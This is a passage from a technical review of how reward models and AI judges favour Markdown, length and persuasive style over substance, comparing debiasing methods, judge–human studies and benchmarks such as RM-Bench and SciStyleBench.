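They blame the lower accuracy on the smaller dataset, which is plausible, but the deletion also removes some kinds of question more than others. Answers to requests for instructions or comparisons often contain lists, so the reward model would have trained on fewer of these requests. Deleting a random 57% of the pairs instead would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from size alone.

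Deleting all formatted answers from the training data removes useful formatting along with decoration, so the reward model can't learn that numbered steps suit installation instructions.

### A separate score for formatting

The alternative keeps all the data. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from *ODIN* (2024), which used it against the preference for long answers. The reward model gets two output layers, called heads, so each answer has a quality score and a format score. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the label:

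ranking loss = −log sigmoid((quality + format of chosen answer) − (quality + format of rejected answer))

This is the usual loss with the score split in two. On its own it gives the model no reason to put the effect of bold into one score and not the other, so the method adds a penalty based on the number of bold words or list items in each answer:

penalty = |correlation of quality score with count| − correlation of format score with count

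The penalty is lowest, at −1, when the quality score has no correlation with the count and the format score correlates perfectly with it. Training minimizes the ranking loss plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the penalties for the chosen and rejected answers. The format score captures whatever bold or lists contribute to predicting the labels. After training, the developer discards the format score and uses only the quality score to train the chatbot.

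Bold was so rare in the data that many training batches contained none. Every count in those batches was zero, so a correlation with the counts was meaningless. At first, the penalty still lowered the bold win rate to 56%, but accuracy on the chat category dropped from 98.3% to 84.2%. The paper then grouped the pairs by whether they contained the pattern, and skipped the penalty for batches without any. This step, which it calls reordering, restored the lost accuracy. For lists, which were much more common, the penalty worked nearly as well without reordering.

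With reordering, the win rate for bold fell from 89% to 54.5% at the lower weight and 52.5% at the higher one. The rate for lists fell from 92.5% to 54% at either weight. Accuracy stayed within about a point of the uncorrected model's in three categories and was 2 to 5 points higher in reasoning.

The paper says the model was evaluated with only r^D, the score for the formatting pattern, but this is almost certainly a slip for r^A, the "authentic" quality score. A score that tracks the amount of bold would favor the bold version in nearly every matched pair and would be a poor guide to which answer is correct, yet the published win rates are near 50% and the chat accuracy is as high as 98%. Using r^A would also match *ODIN*, which keeps the quality head and discards the other.

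Style control on the Arena leaderboard also estimates the effect of formatting in order to set it aside, but this penalty is stricter. Under style control, a model that formats heavily can keep a high rating if it still wins when its opponent formats just as heavily. The penalty pushes the quality score towards having no correlation with lists, even if answers with lists are better on average.

The accuracy figures can't show whether this does any harm, because Zhang and colleagues first removed the test pairs in which only one answer had bold or a list. That was a sensible way to keep formatting from influencing the results, but it also removed the cases in which a list might have been a good reason to prefer an answer. A reward model that no longer gave any credit for numbered steps could get the same scores.

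They also used the corrected reward model to rank eight models from the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first, a system built on GPT-4 Turbo rose from seventh to third, and Llama 3 70B fell from second to fifth. The Claude models had also risen when LMSYS adjusted its 2024 rankings. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 still ranked above a GPT-4 model, probably because the reward model was also a Llama model and was biased toward answers from Llama models.

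*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that a correlation penalty detects only linear relationships. If a reward model's score rose with a few bold phrases and fell with many, its correlation with the number of bold phrases could be zero, even though some bold would still score higher than none. The paper's method trains a small classifier to predict which answer in a pair has the formatting from the difference between the reward model's internal states for the two answers. A penalty then removes as much of the information the classifier uses as possible.

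Comparing two answers to the same prompt also avoids a weakness of the correlation penalty, which compares answers to different prompts. A model could partly satisfy that penalty by lowering the scores of all answers to questions that call for lists, without changing which of two answers to one such question scores higher. But the new method's win rate for bold was 51.2%, essentially the same as the two-head model's 50.5%. The new method reportedly did better on the harder parts of RewardBench. It also aims to remove information about formatting more completely, whether or not the formatting was useful.

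### Editing a finished reward model

Newer methods correct a reward model without retraining it. Sun and colleagues suppress the internal features that respond to Markdown symbols when the model scores an answer. Shinoda and colleagues also intervene at scoring time, correcting for length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text (measured by counting double asterisks). These methods take little compute and work on models whose training data is unavailable. But helpful and pointless lists use the same asterisks and hyphens, so suppressing the model's response to these symbols affects both.

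*BiasReducer*, from September 2026, changes only the last layer of a reward model, which turns the internal state into a score. The method covers seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery. For each one it trains a detector, using natural differences between answers as well as rewrites that deliberately add or remove the attribute. It then finds the direction in which the internal state moves when the detector's output rises, and adjusts the last layer's weights:

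new weights = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

where w is the original set of weights, C is the direction for the attribute, and λ is the strength of the edit. Suppose that heavy formatting adds 0.6 to an answer's score, all of it along this direction. An edit with λ = 0.5 would reduce that bonus to 0.3, and λ = 1 would remove it. With λ = 1.5, heavy formatting would cost the answer 0.3.

The method picks the strength that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy by more than two percentage points on a set of ordinary preference pairs. For each new dataset, it then ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much the edits would change the scores. It applies either the top edit or a combination of up to four, without needing labels for which answers people preferred.

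This also means that the method can't distinguish a justified preference from an unjustified one. For example, if a dataset consisted of requests for instructions and the reward model rightly scored numbered steps higher, its scores would depend strongly on formatting, and the method would be more likely to choose the formatting edit.

The paper tests five reward models on three benchmarks. One of these, Arena-StyleConflict, is the paper's own set of 1,000 arena votes in which the voter preferred the shorter of two answers. The table shows the share of these votes that each reward model agreed with.

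| Reward model | Original | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% | 39.3% | 39.7% |
| GRM-3B | 36.2% | 42.2% | 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| InternLM2-7B | 50.7% | 67.0% | 69.6% |
| GRM-8B | 34.1% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Average | 32.8% | 48.5% | 50.8% |

Two methods that retrained the reward models averaged only 37.6% and 37.0%. On the other two benchmarks, which also test for superficial preferences, up to four edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 and 6.9 points.

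Some of the 18-point improvement on arena votes could come from a new preference for short answers. If so, an edited model would disagree with more of the votes for long answers, but the paper doesn't describe a matching set of those votes.

The two-point limit on lost accuracy offers less protection against this than it seems to. The pairs used to enforce it come from Skywork, a public dataset. According to *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, its chosen answers are shorter on average than its rejected ones, at 623 tokens against 707 with the prompt included. A new preference for short answers would do little harm to accuracy on such data and might even improve it.

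Most of the improvement may also have little to do with formatting. For Qwen3-1.7B, the paper lists four edits chosen for the arena votes. The first is the length edit, at a strength of 1.5, which goes past neutral and penalizes length. Confidence and flattery follow at 0.25 each, then formatting at 1.0. The length edit alone raised agreement by 16.4 points and three edits raised it by 20.8, but with four the gain fell to 16.8. If the edits were added in the order listed, the formatting edit made the result worse. This is one small model, and adding an edit can change the strength of earlier ones, but these results give no evidence that a weaker preference for Markdown produced the improvement.

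*BiasReducer* also trained two small chatbots with the original and edited versions of the Mistral reward model. With the edited version, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and a Llama model's averaged 291 instead of 318. Claude Sonnet 5, as the judge, rated the quality of Qwen's answers slightly higher with the edited version and Llama's almost the same, but on only 100 prompts. The paper doesn't report how much Markdown the chatbots used, so it's unclear whether the edit reduced formatting as well as length. The judge was also instructed not to raise a score for bullet points or headers alone, so its scores might not reflect the loss of a helpful list.

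### Keeping the formatting that helps

Bharadwaj and colleagues compare reward models with people's choices rather than with a 50% rate of preference, so their remedy doesn't try to remove every preference for lists. They trained reward models further on counterfactual pairs designed to weaken the link between superficial features and the preferred answer. On average over the features they studied, the models' disagreement with people fell by 6.9%, and the gap between how often models and people preferred a feature fell by 10.6%. This method could preserve a justified preference for lists, but a model could also match people's overall rate while favoring lists too much in condolence letters and too little in installation guides.

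A direct test would use two groups of matched pairs. The first would contain pairs where readers had been shown to follow the formatted version better, as they might with a long series of steps. The second would contain pairs where the formatting made no difference to readers, like the bold on "Arts & Culture" in the AlpacaEval example. A successful remedy would lower the format win rate in the second group and leave it high in the first. None of these studies appears to include such a test, and a win rate of 50% over all pairs could hide a failure in either group.

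## AI judges and human readers compared on the same formatted and plain answers

An AI judge's preference for markdown does little harm if the people who read the answers share it to the same degree. Testing whether they do requires people and AI judges to choose between the same two versions of an answer. Soumik (2026) ran such a test with five AI judges in *Judging the Judges* and concluded that four of them like markdown far more than people do. The results for the judges are fairly solid, but the figure for people comes from only two annotators, one of whom was Soumik.

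### Markdown against prose

The test used 50 questions, ten each on math, coding, facts, following instructions and creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote two answers to each question, one in markdown and one with the same content in plain prose. Each judge compared every pair twice, once with the markdown version first and once with the prose first, and could choose either answer or call a tie. The score is

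score = share of verdicts for markdown − share of verdicts for prose

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall preference. Adding 1 and halving the result gives the format win rate.

| Judge | Score | Format win rate | Math | Facts | Coding | Instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 88% | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 86% | +0.95 | +0.80 | +0.85 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
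| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 84% | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 70% | +0.25 | +0.70 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 55% | +0.35 | +0.40 | −0.15 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

The top three win rates are in the same range as those Zhang and colleagues found for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. Each topic score comes from only 20 verdicts on ten questions, but all five judges had their lowest score on creative writing, so they don't reward markdown equally across topics. Soumik suggests that on technical questions the judges may be responding to a real gain in readability, which would make part of the preference reasonable. Telling the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict lowered Claude's score to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 0.60.

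The scores depend on the two versions having the same content, and Soumik doesn't report checking this. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't always follow rewriting instructions. When asked to expand 50 short answers for a separate test of length, it made 16 of them shorter. Soumik also doesn't give the lengths of the markdown and prose versions. This matters most for Llama, whose score for preferring longer answers (+0.44) was slightly higher than its score for markdown. Claude weakly preferred shorter answers (−0.12), so length can't explain much of its +0.68 score for markdown.

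### Two annotators and 30 pairs

Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and chose the answer they would prefer to read and use. They saw rendered markdown, with headers, bullets and bold type. Soumik writes that this exactly matched what the judges saw, but AI judges receive the raw symbols. Rendering probably made the annotators more likely to choose markdown, since raw symbols are harder to read, so the difference doesn't undermine Soumik's conclusion.

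| | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Tie | Format win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 23% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% | 57% |
| Two annotators | 57% | 43% | 0% | 57% |

Soumik compares the figures in the first column, which puts Llama 17 points above the annotators. But Llama chose prose only once in 30 pairs and called seven ties. If ties count as half a win, Llama leads the annotators by 28 points, about the same as Claude does, and GPT-4o matches the annotators exactly.

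Llama's 85% is also hard to reconcile with its 70% on the full set. Its score on these 30 pairs is +0.70, so the other 20 would have to average −0.05 to bring the total down to +0.40. More likely, the judges' figures for the 30 pairs come only from the original order, in which markdown was always first, and Llama tends to favor the first answer. Soumik found almost no preference for either position, but tested this with identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. If order is the explanation, 70% is the fairer figure for Llama, and its lead over the annotators shrinks to 13 points.

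The annotators' 57% is 34 choices out of 60, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 70% if the choices were independent. The judges' shares are also uncertain, since each gave only 30 verdicts. The same kind of calculation gives a range for markdown of 56% to 86% for Llama and 66% to 93% for Claude. Both overlap with the annotators' range, but the two Gemini models' ranges don't. Overlap doesn't rule out a difference, and the 27-point gap between Claude and the annotators is still almost three standard errors.

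However, the 60 choices weren't independent, because each annotator made 30 of them. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%. The interval of 44% to 70% is an estimate of how often these two people might choose markdown on other pairs, not how often other people would. If each annotator counted as one observation, a standard 95% interval would cover everything from 0% to 100%. Soumik argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro would be far above the human rate even if that rate were 70%, which is a fair argument about these two annotators but not about readers in general.

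Soumik also knew what the study was testing. Randomizing which answer came first kept the annotators from learning a pattern, but they could still see which answer had bullets. Soumik reasonably excluded the answers of a third volunteer, who picked "Response 1" all 30 times. Including them would have lowered the human share for markdown to 53%.

The two annotators agreed on only 16 of the 30 pairs, about as often as chance would produce. The published percentages imply that both chose markdown on ten pairs and prose on six. Soumik takes the low agreement as a sign that the choice is "genuinely ambiguous" for people. It could also mean that each annotator had firm but different tastes, which a larger group could reveal.

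### Bias as a gap between judge and reader

The study uses two definitions of bias. For the scores, any departure from a tie counts as bias. For the comparison with people, bias is a systematic preference that human readers do not share, or

gap = judge's format win rate − readers' format win rate on the same pairs

By this definition, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a 40-point gap and GPT-4o has none. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied much the same standard to reward models. This standard allows for formatting that really helps readers, unlike a target of 50%.

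But a gap can also arise because people are less consistent than models. Suppose that both choose according to

P(choose markdown) = sigmoid(q × quality lead + f × formatting lead)

where q and f are the weights on quality and formatting. In Soumik's pairs the quality lead is meant to be zero, so only f matters. The annotators' 57% corresponds to a formatting term of 0.27, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% to one of 3.4. Gemini could care far more about formatting. Or it could be about 13 times as consistent, with both q and f 13 times as large. In that case a given amount of formatting would make up for the same loss of quality with Gemini as with the annotators. Thirteen times is a lot, but Soumik ran the judges at a setting that keeps random variation low. Without pairs that differ in quality, the data can't separate the two explanations.

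An AI judge can match human readers on average while making opposite choices on individual answers, so a gap of zero doesn't prove good judgment. Soumik concludes that GPT-4o "appears to track human preference", but GPT-4o leaned towards prose for coding and towards markdown for facts, and the paper gives no human results by topic for comparison. The judges and annotators also answered different questions. The judges' basic prompt asked for a verdict between two responses, while the annotators said which answer they would rather read and use, which may not be the one they thought was better.

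### Earlier and larger comparisons

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, tested people and models on richly formatted answers. It found that rich formatting sways both, according to the summary by Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). The preference is therefore unlikely to be unique to AI judges.

The test was less controlled than Soumik's, though. The 2024 dataset has two GPT-4 answers to each of 142 questions, and GPT-4 then rewrote answers to add emojis and markdown. In one example, an answer about night and day gained a header, several emojis and bold phrases. Shin and Sala (2026) point out in *VoirDire* that the rewrites can also rephrase or expand the original, so a judge who preferred one may have liked the new wording.

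Shin and Sala reused these rewrites with ten small open models as judges, each grading answers from 1 to 10. The panel's average grade changed by 0.51 points when an answer gained rich formatting and by 0.33 when it gained references. These are absolute changes, so they include drops in the grade. Shin and Sala also prove, for a simple model of judges' scores, that agreement among judges can't show whether they are responding to quality or to a surface feature they all favor. Judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all preferred markdown in Soumik's test, which rules out a quirk of one company's models but doesn't show that the preference is a bias.

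A much larger comparison uses ordinary arena votes. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, had six AI judges compare the answers from about 5,000 Chatbot Arena battles and set their verdicts against the visitors' votes. The model behind the analysis is

judge's score = b × people's score + g × style feature

with one g for each of several dozen features. A positive g means that the judge values the feature more than people do.

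All six judges favored bold text more than people did, with a gap (g) ranging from 0.25 for GPT-4.1 to 0.77 for Llama 3.1 8B, all statistically significant. There was no detectable gap for lists or headers. People favored long answers more than the judges did (negative g). GPT-4.1's figure for bold doesn't necessarily mean it is less biased, because its figures for length and creativity were also the smallest, which suggests a difference in scale.

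Whether GPT-4 Turbo, which Maia Polo and colleagues tested as an extra judge, is biased toward lists depends on the definition of bias. In Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, it favored both lists and bold, so it is biased on both by the stricter standard, which counts any departure from 50% as bias. Compared with arena voters, it had an excess preference for bold (0.38) but not for lists (−0.07), so only its preference for bold is a bias if the standard is a gap with readers.

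This comparison has thousands of votes instead of 60, but it is observational, like the other analyses of arena votes. If answers with more bold tend to be more accurate, and AI judges notice errors that voters miss, the judges will seem to favor bold more than voters do. The analysis includes ratings of qualities such as coherence and consistency, but a language model supplied them.

The method may also attribute an effect to the wrong formatting feature. To check the method, Maia Polo and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to give lower scores to answers with headers. The estimated penalty was 1.0 for headers and 3.1 for lists. GPT-4o-mini may really have penalized lists too, but the result is a reason not to rely heavily on the contrast between bold and lists.

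The gap for bold also disappeared on BigGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers that people and AI judges graded one at a time against detailed criteria. Such criteria may reduce the effect of layout on grades, or the graders may have had different tastes from arena visitors.

When the researchers split the arena questions into technical and non-technical ones, judges and people no longer differed significantly on the technical ones. The researchers suggest that the disagreement is mainly about subjective questions, but the estimates for bold don't support this. The estimated gaps were similar in both groups (0.28 and 0.24 for GPT-4.1, and 0.52 in both for GPT-4o-mini), so the smaller sample probably explains the loss of significance. If the true gap is also similar for both kinds of question, people may share some of the stronger preference for markdown that Soumik's judges had on technical questions.

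French arena votes confirm that people also have some preference for formatting. In Zilinskas and colleagues' data, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into a 54–46 one. This estimate was adjusted for the model and other formatting, but not for length. For lists, the odds were 6.6% higher, or about 52–48. Soumik's 57% for markdown as a whole is therefore believable as a human average, but the French data can't confirm it because those answers also differed in content.

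### Newer judges and a better test

Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, and developers have since replaced most of these judges with stronger models. There seems to be no similar comparison of people with the leading models of late 2026. Lukassen and colleagues tested five 2026 models as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for nine biases, but not for formatting bias. The 2026 models hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. This is weak evidence about formatting, because Soumik's judges strongly preferred markdown even though position had very little effect on them.

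A decisive study would need many more readers. Estimating their format win rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 384 independent choices. If each reader judged ten pairs and one reader's choices had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the study would need about 730 choices from 73 readers. The readers should be ordinary users who don't know the hypothesis, and they should answer the same question as the AI judges, with the same option to call a tie. Showing some readers raw symbols instead of rendered markdown would help measure how much of their preference depends on the display.

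The pairs should include answers that began as prose and answers that began as lists, and editors should check that both versions have the same facts and about the same length. The study should also plant mistakes of different sizes in either version. Researchers could then estimate f/q, the amount of quality that formatting can make up for, separately for readers and for each judge. A more consistent rater would have a higher f and q but the same ratio. If markdown made up for a wrong date with an AI judge but not with readers, the judge would be biased even if both preferred markdown when the facts were the same.

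## Benchmarks in which the worse answer has the better formatting

Matched pairs show whether a judge prefers formatting, but not whether that preference outweighs a mistake. Some benchmarks test this by putting the mistake in the longer or more elaborate answer.

### Flawed answers in 2023

In *Style Over Substance*, an early experiment, Wu and Aji (2023) varied the length, grammar and accuracy of answers but not their formatting. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, then corrected answers that didn't follow the instructions. Some answers had minor errors, such as invented names, and some had major ones, such as advice to treat stress with ten cups of coffee a day. Others were accurate but badly spelled or ungrammatical. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Crowd workers, 20 experts and two AI judges compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted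 their choices to Elo ratings.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

GPT-4 rated the longer answers with several minor errors 110 points above the short correct ones, which means choosing them about 65% of the time. It rated ungrammatical answers below those with major errors. The crowd workers rated even answers with major errors above short correct ones. The experts didn't, but they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Some of the preference for length is reasonable, since a 50-word answer about coping with stress may leave out useful advice.

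A judge may prefer a longer answer with errors because it misses them or gives them little weight. When Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 only about accuracy, it rated the short correct answers 165 points above the longer ones with minor errors. It could evidently recognize many of the errors but gave them too little weight in its overall verdict. The crowd workers still rated the longer, flawed answers higher when asked about accuracy, so they had probably missed the errors.

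### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) added Markdown to this kind of test, with nearly 1,400 questions in chat, code, math and safety. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then a version with a planted error, and people checked both. For code and math, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept one right answer and one wrong one. In safety, the better answer refuses a dangerous request or helps with a harmless one that only sounds dangerous. GPT-4o wrote all the answers except the harmful ones, which came from an uncensored Llama model, so a reward model usually can't succeed just by recognizing a stronger model's writing.

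GPT-4o's original answers were detailed and used Markdown. The researchers had it remove the Markdown to make a plain version, then summarize that to make a concise one. Three versions of each answer give nine comparisons per question:

| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed, plain | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
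| **Correct answer: detailed, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Each difficulty score is the average of three cells, and random guessing would score 50%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the best overall score in 2024, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. The 46.6% is this model's score alone, although the paper's abstract presents it as an average for leading models. Of the 36 models in the full results, 26 scored below 50% on hard comparisons.

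The model's overall score of 46.6% is close to chance, but it averages very different scores across subjects. The model was right on 34% of hard comparisons in chat, 28% in math and 31% in code, which implies about 93% in safety. Style hardly matters in safety comparisons because a refusal is so different from, say, instructions for robbing a bank. When the mistake was a wrong fact or a faulty step, the model chose the more elaborate wrong answer about two times out of three.

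FsfairX preferred bold text in 95.5% of Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs. It chose the correct chat answer 72% of the time when the styles matched, but only 19% of the time in hard comparisons, where the wrong answer was more elaborate. OffsetBias, the retrained version of FsfairX, scored 81% and 39%. It chose elaborate wrong answers less often even though it preferred lists more strongly when the content was the same. How often a judge prefers one formatting feature is therefore a poor guide to how often it will overlook a mistake.

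The hard comparisons test length more than Markdown. Two of the three cells compare a concise correct answer with a detailed wrong one, and in chat the concise answers average 40 tokens while the detailed ones average over 350. The third cell compares plain text with Markdown, but it doesn't isolate formatting either. Correct safety answers average 172 tokens in plain text and 385 with Markdown, a difference too large to come from the symbols alone. In one example, about Schrödinger's cat, the plain version also leaves out the Geiger counter and the poison. The code answers are a better test of formatting because the two versions are close in length, at 628 and 664 tokens.

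A model can also score well on hard comparisons, where the correct answer is the plainer one, because it is biased toward plain answers. This seems to be true of SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model that the researchers tested as a reward model. It scored 69.4% on hard comparisons but only 57.5% on easy ones, where the correct answer has more formatting.

### The weight of style and the weight of a mistake

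The three difficulty scores give a rough estimate of f/q, the amount of quality that style can make up for. Let q be the advantage in log-odds that an answer gets from being correct, and f the advantage it gets from being more elaborate. Then

easy = sigmoid(q + f), normal = sigmoid(q), hard = sigmoid(q − f)

With scores in log-odds, q is the normal score and f is half the gap between the easy and hard scores. If f/q is 1, an elaborate style raises an answer's score as much as a typical mistake lowers it. The table applies this calculation to two models from the 2024 benchmark and four whose scores appear in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a series of reward models.

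| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | q | f | f/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.74 | −0.26 | −0.35 |
| INF-ORM (70B) | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 2.94 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
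| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 3.44 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

An elaborate style offset a typical mistake almost exactly in the best model of 2024, and offset about 15% of one in the last model in the table. Most of the change came from detecting mistakes better, since q more than tripled while f roughly halved. The Qwen3 and Llama-3.1-8B versions of Skywork-V2 have nearly the same f, so the Llama version's 16-point lead on hard comparisons seems to come entirely from detecting mistakes better.

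These figures are rough because the formula treats every mistake as equally easy to spot and f combines length with Markdown. Small differences between models are also unreliable, since scores can vary between papers. InternLM2-20B, a 2024 model, scored 50.7% on hard comparisons in the original paper and 62.8% in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

The highest scores published by late 2026 seem to be those of the 40M version of Skywork-V2, released in July 2025, which averages 96.0% over the three difficulty levels. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) reported an average of 91.5% for its best version, which uses a general language model with 27 billion parameters. Skywork-V2's developers trained the models on 26 million pairs that they had selected with the help of human checks and AI judges. For the 40M version, they also used discarded pairs with the labels reversed. In a test of one stage of this process, filtering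 by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3.

Other reward models are still close to chance. The five open models in *BiasReducer*, from September 2026, averaged 52.5% on hard comparisons before editing.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) shows that hard scores can also rise without any improvement in spotting mistakes. The researchers estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's performance on easy, normal and hard comparisons, reweighted the pairs, and retrained the model. Its hard score rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but its easy score fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and its normal score dropped slightly. By the formula above, f fell from 1.13 to 0.38 and q fell from 0.88 to 0.80.

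The retrained model relied less on style but was no better at recognizing a wrong answer. The method used RM-Bench to choose the weights, and on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the more elaborate answer is the correct one in practice.

### Judges that grade style separately

RM-Bench has an answer key, but many benchmarks with AI judges do not. Arena-Hard-Auto, for example, has 500 questions and an AI judge that compares each model's answers with those of an early GPT-4. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed the judge's instructions to have it also compare the answers on five criteria, but did not tell it how to weigh them. The table shows how closely models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over four judges.

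| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The correlation for style is almost perfect, but it doesn't show that layout determined the verdicts. "Style" here is the judge's own rating, which may include tone and clarity. A judge that already prefers an answer may rate its style higher to match. The five criteria also overlap, because a much stronger model tends to do better on several at once.

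Rewriting the answers gives better evidence of cause and effect. Feuer and colleagues changed one important fact in each of their highest-scoring model's answers, and its score fell by 13%. When they told GPT-4o-mini to compress the answers as much as possible but keep every fact, the score fell by 63%. A sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

The rewrites aren't equally severe, since sarcasm affects the whole answer while one false statement leaves most of a long answer intact. The judge, also GPT-4o-mini, may have missed some of the false facts. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a model could gain more on this benchmark by improving its manner than by getting more facts right. None of the rewrites changed only the Markdown, so we can't tell from this result how much of that gain could come from formatting.

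The researchers combined 19 existing tests into SOS-Bench to compare judges' scores with performance on questions that have known answers. Its 152,380 items cover world knowledge, instruction-following and safety. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on three sets of example answers, then trained each version further on preference pairs with DPO. Each cell gives the score before and after DPO.

| Example answers | Knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Judge's score |
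|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Before DPO, the Tulu model was the best of the three on knowledge, instruction-following and safety, but the judge gave it the lowest score. The judge gave the highest score to the Magpie model, which was the worst on instruction-following and safety. DPO then raised the judge's score for every model while knowledge fell.

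The abstract's conclusion that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with these measures is still too strong. Safety improved along with the judge's score in all three cases, by five points for Magpie. The changes in instruction-following were within the margin of error.

The judge's scores were a poor guide, probably in part because style and completeness weighed heavily in them. The benchmark also has only 500 questions spread over many subjects, so a judge has few chances to discover what a model doesn't know, and it has no answer key for checking the model's facts. All three models were also trained with DPO on UltraFeedback preference pairs labeled by GPT-4, and the judge was a GPT-4 model, so the training may have taught them what this kind of judge likes.

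### Persuasive research proposals

AI judges also help choose which machine-generated research ideas deserve an experiment. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciStyleBench, a benchmark that tests whether writing style affects these choices. The researchers took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and used DeepSeek-V3 to make 15 variants of each. None is a formatting variant. Nine are meant to keep the substance, including a paraphrase, a plain version and versions that are wordier, grander or more confident. The other six change the substance by removing support for the idea, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information, sometimes in more persuasive language.

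The benchmark's style index is the average absolute difference between a judge's scores for a restyled idea and for a paraphrase. For four general-purpose judges it was 0.57 points, with larger differences for clarity (1.19) and feasibility (0.70). A wordier explanation may be less clear, but it shouldn't make an experiment less feasible. The index ignores the direction of each change, so it can't show whether grand language raised or lowered scores. Random variation in a judge's scores also increases it. Some rewrites also changed the content. Human reviewers thought 92.5% of a sample of 240 kept the original substance.

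Another measure compares the scores judges give to a sound idea in plain language and a weak one in persuasive language. The four judges scored the sound idea higher 55% of the time on average. With no background literature, the rate ranged from 94% for Qwen3.5-4B to 1% for Llama-3.1-8B. These rates aren't comparable with the 50% chance level in RM-Bench, because a tie counts as a failure. A judge that gives every idea the same score would get 0% without ever preferring the weak one.

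Telling the judges to consider the influence of style raised the average only to 57%. Ji and colleagues then trained a small helper model to identify each proposal's style and warn the judge about it. With these warnings, the judges scored the sound idea higher 90% of the time, though some of this gain may come from the helper learning to recognize the kinds of rewrite used in the benchmark.

The style index fell only from 0.57 to 0.50, so changing just the wording still shifted the judges' scores almost as much as before. With warnings from a larger, untrained helper, the index rose to 1.00, yet the judges still favored the sound idea 85% of the time. Reducing a judge's sensitivity to style is therefore a separate problem from preventing style from outweighing substance.

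## Experiments on whether headings, lists and bold help readers

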